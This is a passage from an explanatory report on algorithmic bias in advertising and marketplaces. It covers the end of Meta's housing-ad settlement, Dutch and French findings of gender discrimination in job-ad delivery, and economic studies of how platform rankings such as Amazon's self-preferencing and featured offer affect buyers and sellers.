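The settlement's extended term ended on 27 June 2026. The parties do not appear to have announced an extension, and without one Meta no longer has to run the system, meet the targets or report its results under the agreement. It is unclear whether the company still runs the system voluntarily. Public information had become sparse well before the term ended. The agreement called for a compliance report every four months, or about ten over the full term, but the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists only five reviews.

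The limits on targeting have outlasted the settlement in at least some form. Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for developers, states that adverts for housing, jobs and financial products must be open to all genders and generally to all ages from 18 up. These limits do not address the problem the 2019 audit found, because the auction can still skew who sees an advert that is open to everyone.

Others can still sue Meta in the United States after the end of the settlement, because the Justice Department gave up only its own claims under the Fair Housing Act. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeal court allowed a woman to pursue a claim that Facebook had withheld insurance adverts from women and older people. The court rejected the company's argument that federal law protected it as a host of other people's content, but did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated.

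### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe, the disputes have been about job adverts. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, bought Facebook adverts for real vacancies and asked Facebook to show them to adults of any gender. In its first test, in Britain in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. It later found similar patterns in other countries, including the Netherlands and France.

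In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints, decided that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the case with Global Witness. Bureau Clara Wichmann's lawyer Berty Bannor describes the evidence in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The adverts came from the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral pictures and wording, so the employers' presentation is unlikely to have caused the gender skew.

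France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It found indirect discrimination, asked Meta to correct it and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Meta said it disagreed. Neither body can force the company to comply, but a court may take their findings into account.

Unlike the Domino's and Instacart comparison, these tests did not match jobs by qualifications, so they cannot separate bias from differences in people's training. This gap matters less under the EU rule on indirect discrimination, because the company must justify the disadvantage, and Meta has the data to show whether qualifications explain the result.

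The Variance Reduction System was built for the United States, and the Dutch and French findings do not require Meta to adopt it. It had little effect on the job adverts in the 2025 test, so copying it without binding targets might not achieve much.

### Did anyone gain a home or a job?

Nobody has measured what happens after these adverts are shown. Meta, its reviewer and the outside researchers measured only impressions, people reached or cost, and the audit of Chinese job boards has the same gap. A landlord can still turn a woman down because of her income or ethnicity after the advert reaches her.

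People who aren't shown an advert may still find the home. The settlement required Meta to keep a public library where anyone can search current housing adverts, and most homes are also advertised elsewhere. But a small change in who sees an advert could matter a great deal when a landlord accepts the first suitable applicant.

Meta was in the best position to find out whether the system changed who responded to adverts or got homes. Its live experiment randomly assigned adverts to run with or without the system, so it could have compared how many women and men, or how many members of each estimated ethnic group, clicked on the adverts or contacted the advertiser. Timmaraju and colleagues report only the change in the gap. With advertisers' cooperation, Meta could also have tracked whether some of those contacts led to a signed lease. The settlement required none of this. Meta's compliance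 reports also left out the number of people reached, so the Justice Department could confirm that the gap had narrowed but not whether any more Black families had seen adverts for homes.

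## What biased product rankings cost buyers and sellers

The audits of job boards, hiring software and adverts measured whom a system recommended or reached, but most did not measure how much money anyone gained or lost as a result. Economists who study online marketplaces estimate how rankings affect prices, purchases and profits. Much of their evidence comes from Amazon, which ranks other sellers' products and also competes with those sellers.

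### An adviser with no stake in the sale

These economists call a ranking biased when it departs from the one an independent adviser would give. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen other objectives that can pull a platform away from that benchmark, including promoting its own goods, selling prominent places and keeping users from leaving. A few, such as safety and the public interest, may be good reasons to depart from it, so bias in this sense does not always do harm.

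Suppose a marketplace offers two kettles. Each costs 6 to make and sells for 10. A buyer would value the first at 14 and the second at 13, and buys whichever the platform ranks higher. The platform takes a commission of 1 on the first and 2 on the second.

| | First kettle on top | Second kettle on top |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer (value minus price) | 4 | 3 |
| Seller (price minus cost and commission) | 3 | 2 |
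| Platform (commission) | 1 | 2 |
| Total surplus | 8 | 7 |

The adviser would put the first kettle on top. The platform earns 1 more by steering the buyer to the second, but the buyer loses 1 and the total surplus falls from 8 to 7. The sellers together also lose 1, because the first seller loses 3 and the second gains 2.

The best ranking is harder to identify when prices differ. In a second paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), Franck and Peitz write a simple ranking rule as

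score = value − α × price.

The rule maximizes buyers' surplus when α is 1 and, if all the goods cost the same to make, the combined surplus of buyers and sellers when α is 0. If the second kettle were worth 15 to the buyer and sold at 12, she would get a surplus of only 3, but the total surplus would be 9. An adviser who cared only about her would still choose the first kettle, while one who gave sellers equal weight would choose the second.

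Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) allow for both views. They call a ranking biased if its outcome falls short of the best attainable combination of buyer and seller surplus. The steering in the table is biased by this definition, because the buyer could have had 1 more while the seller and platform together still received 4.

### What happens when sellers change their prices

The table holds prices fixed, but sellers will adjust their prices to rank well under whatever rule the platform uses. Suppose the platform ranks the original two kettles by value minus price. The second seller breaks even at a price of 8, which would leave the buyer with a surplus of 5. To stay on top, the first seller has to match that surplus by cutting its price to 9, which raises the buyer's surplus from 4 to 5.

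If the platform ranks by commission instead, sellers can't move up the ranking by cutting their prices. If the buyer looked no further, the second seller could raise its price almost to 13, leaving her with next to no gain. Steering therefore costs her 1 if prices stay fixed, but up to 5 once sellers adjust them.

Franck and Peitz warn that allowing for such responses can turn an estimated loss into a gain, or the reverse. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, also considers advertising. When a platform sends more visits to better products, it changes what sellers gain from buying adverts and from cutting prices, so the paper treats a benefit to buyers as something that must be shown.

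### Shutting out rivals and exploiting users

Franck and Peitz sort the possible harms into foreclosure, which weakens competition, and exploitation, which takes money from people who already depend on the platform.

Foreclosure can shut out rival products or rival platforms. If a platform hides a seller whose low price was keeping other sellers' prices down, the favoured seller can charge more. If it demotes merchants who offer better terms on another site, buyers have less reason to try that site, which may never grow large enough to compete.

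Exploitation includes the commission steering in the example. A platform can also make its unpaid results worse so that sellers have to buy adverts to be seen, or use what it knows about users to extract more from them. It can do any of this without selling anything itself. In the theoretical model in *Recommendation Power and Competition* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025), even two competing firms both make recommendations that reduce total surplus under some conditions.

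Competition cases have mostly concerned self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own offers above better ones from others. The European Commission fined Google €890 million in its first penalty against the company under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. Of this, €460 million was for self-preferencing in Google Search (Abi Hanna, 2026, *Premières sanctions pour Google au titre du DMA*). The rest was for breaching a rule that protects businesses' freedom to direct customers to offers outside the platform. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that its search results favour its own products over ones it knows to be better. Neither case provides an estimate of what buyers lost, since a fine is a punishment for a breach and not a measure of damage.

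### Harm without a bad motive

A platform may also distort competition while trying to serve its users well. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) starts from biases that computer scientists have documented, such as popularity bias and incumbency bias, which favours items with a long record over new ones.

Suppose a newcomer makes a better kettle than the market leader and sells it for less. The recommender has no sales data on the new kettle and ranks it low, starting the same feedback loop that left restaurants without visitors in the simulation of American cities. According to Fletcher and colleagues, the leader then faces less pressure to cut its price or improve its kettle, and other firms may decide that entering the market isn't worth the cost. Sales become more concentrated and buyers pay more for less variety, even though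 the platform only meant to recommend what people would like.

The argument is plausible but rests mainly on reasoning from first principles. In 2023, Fletcher and colleagues knew of only three papers that directly examined how such biases affect markets, and they had co-written two of them. Of the three, two were simulations, which found that recommenders tend to increase concentration, and one was a theoretical model of pricing and quality.

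Experiments with real users have had mixed results. In a field experiment on Spotify that Fletcher and colleagues describe, Holtz and co-authors (2020) found that recommendations led people to stream more podcasts but made each person's listening less varied. Listening across all users became more varied, probably because the system led different people to different podcasts. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) found that the opposite can also happen: individuals buy a wider mix while total sales become more concentrated. A narrow list for each user is therefore poor evidence that a few suppliers are taking the whole market.

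### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record shoppers' search results. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar prices, ratings and other visible features. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives to sponsored products.

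A better position is not proof of bias, because the brands may have qualities that the researchers could not see. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), the same team therefore ran an experiment on what the brands are worth to buyers. They recruited American adults who often shopped on Amazon, and 1,579 of them completed the main task between June and October 2023:

1. The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups. It hid Amazon's brands from the first group, hid an equal number of random products from the second and changed nothing for the third.
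2. Each person chose six products from categories such as batteries, T-shirts and toothpaste.
3. One person in three received one of their chosen products and the rest of a $50 budget as a gift card, so they had a reason to choose with care.
4. The extension stayed on for another eight weeks of ordinary shopping.

Compared with people who saw the site unchanged, people who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings. They did not search for longer or turn to other shops more often. The clearest difference was that the products they chose had fewer customer reviews, averaging about 19,000 compared with about 28,000 for the other group. The two groups were similarly satisfied, but only 158 people answered that question.

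To turn choices into money, Farronato and colleagues fitted a model of how much shoppers value price, brand, delivery and position in the results. They then used it to simulate other rankings in the categories where Amazon has brands:

| Change | Buyer surplus per search |
|---|---|
| None | $3.23 |
| Remove Amazon's brands | $3.06 (5.4% lower) |
| Remove the same number of random products | $3.14 (3.0% lower) |
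| Move Amazon's brands down six places | About $3.22 (0.3% lower) |

Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon's brands ranked an average of six places higher than similar-looking products in unpaid results. The brands still had an advantage of about five places after the team also accounted for the hidden qualities implied by people's choices. Removing that advantage left buyers 0.26% worse off, or about a cent per search. The team's explanation is that some shoppers strongly prefer Amazon's brands, and a ranking based on average tastes makes those products harder for them to find.

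The 5.4% loss from removing Amazon's brands should be interpreted more cautiously. In this kind of model, nearly every extra product adds some value because it might suit somebody best. Removing random products instead produces more than half of the same loss, so much of it comes from having fewer products to choose from rather than from anything special about Amazon's brands. Higher prices from other sellers account for only about a tenth of the loss.

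The effect on sellers is probably much larger than the effect on buyers, because a buyer who misses one brand of battery finds another at a similar price, while the seller loses the sale. The team's estimate of how position affects choice implies that a product falling from tenth place to sixteenth becomes about 23% less likely to be chosen, and each of the six products that move up one place becomes 4% to 5% more likely. These figures are rough because the estimate is imprecise, but they explain why rivals complain about a practice that hardly affects shoppers.

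The simulations allow other sellers to change their prices but not to improve their products, leave the market or enter it. The team took shoppers' average sensitivity to price from outside evidence because the experiment did not vary prices. Andrey Fradkin, one of the three researchers, has since joined Amazon, but according to the paper, the team completed the research before he did.

Amazon's ranking may also have changed. May (2025), in *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says*, reports research on millions of search listings that found Amazon's products began to disappear from results in 2023, as American and European enforcers increased their scrutiny. The advantage of five or six places may therefore be out of date.

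### The offer behind the "Buy Now" button

Several merchants, sometimes including Amazon itself, often sell the same product on Amazon. The site chooses at most one offer to feature, which a buyer gets by pressing the main purchase button. Lee and Musolff (2023), in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, studied this choice for 50,486 products between August 2018 and March 2020, using data from a company that adjusts merchants' prices automatically. Comparing offers for an identical product avoids the hidden differences in product quality that complicate studies of brands, though merchants can still differ in delivery and reliability.

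An estimated 34% of Amazon buyers consider only the featured offer. Industry experts estimate that about 80% of Amazon sales go through the featured offer, but many of those buyers would have chosen the same offer anyway because it was cheap. Lowering an offer's price also greatly raises its chance of being featured, which makes demand about 40% more sensitive to price, on average, than it would be if the algorithm ignored price.

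The algorithm also favours Amazon as if Amazon's price were 6% lower. To measure the effect, Lee and Musolff simulated the market with and without this advantage, letting other merchants change their prices and decide whether to sell the product. Buyers were better off with the advantage than without it, by about $9 per product per month. Other merchants together lost about $1.60, and the number selling each product fell by only 0.02 on average.

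Buyers gain because they appear to favor Amazon's offers even more than the algorithm does. In the model, they value buying from Amazon as much as a 29% discount, perhaps because they worry about counterfeits. But Lee and Musolff had no data on Amazon's own sales, so they inferred this preference from the sales other merchants lost when Amazon was present. They also assumed Amazon would not use its advantage to charge more. If it raised its prices by more than 2%, buyers would be worse off.

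The algorithm's preference for low prices threatens merchants more than its preference for Amazon does. Lee and Musolff compared the algorithm with a system that showed a random offer to the 34% of buyers who consider only one. Before merchants could enter or leave, the real algorithm lowered the cheapest price by an average of 28% of the manufacturer's suggested price. In the long run, it also left 4.4 fewer merchants per product, mainly by excluding those with high costs. The comparison is biased in the algorithm's favor, since buyers who knew that the featured offer was random would probably look further. Still, a ranking can drive out many sellers while making buyers much better off.

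Amazon sometimes features no offer, most often when even the cheapest is above the suggested price. It used to forbid merchants to charge less on other sites, but dropped the rule in Europe by 2013 and in the United States by March 2019. Lee and Musolff suggest that withholding the featured place may have a similar effect. Germany's competition authority has objected that Amazon interferes with sellers' freedom to set their own prices by hiding offers it considers too expensive. In Franck and Peitz's terms, this policy could protect buyers from high prices or Amazon from cheaper rivals, and the same ranking data could fit either motive.

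### Why one estimate is far higher

Etro's (2023) survey, *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, gives a reason to expect small harms. A marketplace loses commissions when it diverts buyers from other sellers, so it normally gains from promoting its own product only if that product is cheap to supply or attractive to buyers. Etro finds that the conditions for harmful self-preferencing are rarely met in recent theory.

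Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff (2026) reach a much more pessimistic result in *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation*, which models how a platform divides buyers' attention among other people's products. Some sellers offer a high-quality niche product that only certain buyers want, and others offer a mass-market product that suits everyone. The platform takes a share of sellers' profits, so it wants each buyer to find exactly one niche product she likes. If she found several, competition between their sellers would lower the price.

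The argument is easiest to follow with niche products alone. If a buyer comes across *m* suitable ones on average, and the number varies at random, then

- the chance that she finds exactly one is *m*e⁻ᵐ, and sellers' total profit is proportional to this;
- the chance that she finds at least two is 1 − e⁻ᵐ − *m*e⁻ᵐ, and her own surplus is proportional to this.

Profit is highest when *m* is 1. She then has a 37% chance of finding exactly one and a 26% chance of finding more. If *m* were 3, she would have a 15% chance of finding exactly one and an 80% chance of finding more. She would be much better off, but the sellers and the platform would earn less than half as much. The platform therefore stops adding niche products soon after *m* reaches 1 and fills the remaining places with mass-market ones, however good its search technology becomes.

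Cai and colleagues estimate that buyers on Amazon lose 63% of the surplus they could have had. They calculated this loss, rather than measuring it, from figures on demand for niche products and Amazon's own labels for how well products match searches. Their model assumes that the platform maximises its income from sellers and that buyers cannot go elsewhere. When buyers in the model can leave, the loss shrinks, and it disappears if they leave readily enough. Amazon's customers are somewhere between these extremes, and the experiment with hidden brands does little to show where, because its shoppers had no strong reason to leave.

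The 63% and the one cent per search are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Farronato and colleagues moved one company's brands by six places and left the rest of the ranking alone, while Cai and colleagues compared the whole ranking with an ideal one. Self-preferencing could therefore do buyers almost no harm on a site whose ranking serves them badly in other ways.

### Why economists and fairness researchers seldom meet

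Fletcher and colleagues found a large computer science literature on biased recommendations but far less economic research on how these biases affect markets. Economists who model steering generally assume that the platform knows exactly what each buyer wants, and they study how it uses that knowledge. Computer scientists study what goes wrong when the platform has to guess what buyers want, but their tests usually leave out prices.

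The two fields also have different ideas of a good outcome. An independent adviser would always put the first kettle on top, because the buyer values it slightly more. Under a fairness metric that requires equal exposure, this would be unfair to the second seller, and the kettles would have to alternate in the top position. If buyers always bought the top one, alternating would reduce their average surplus from 4 to 3.5 and the total surplus from 8 to 7.5. An economist would call the alternating ranking biased. Under a metric that requires exposure in proportion to relevance, the second kettle would still get 93% as much exposure as the first, because the buyer values it at 13 and the first at 14.

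Researchers in either field can miss a harm that the other field's measures would show. Exposure stays the same if the top seller raises its price from 10 to 13, so an exposure metric does not capture the buyer's loss of 3. Total surplus does not depend on which of two equally good sellers makes the sale. A platform could send every buyer to the same seller for years without lowering total surplus, as long as the price stayed the same and the other seller remained in business.

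The available data reinforce the division. Public datasets for testing recommenders record ratings and clicks but seldom include what an item cost to make or what its seller earned, so the researchers who proposed fairness based on sellers' income had to borrow or invent those figures. Economists have prices and can estimate costs from them, but they rarely know the ranking algorithm or which sellers belong to a disadvantaged group. Lee and Musolff add the losses of all other merchants into a single total, so their figure of $1.60 per product per month would be the same whether every merchant lost a little or a few small firms bore nearly all of the loss.
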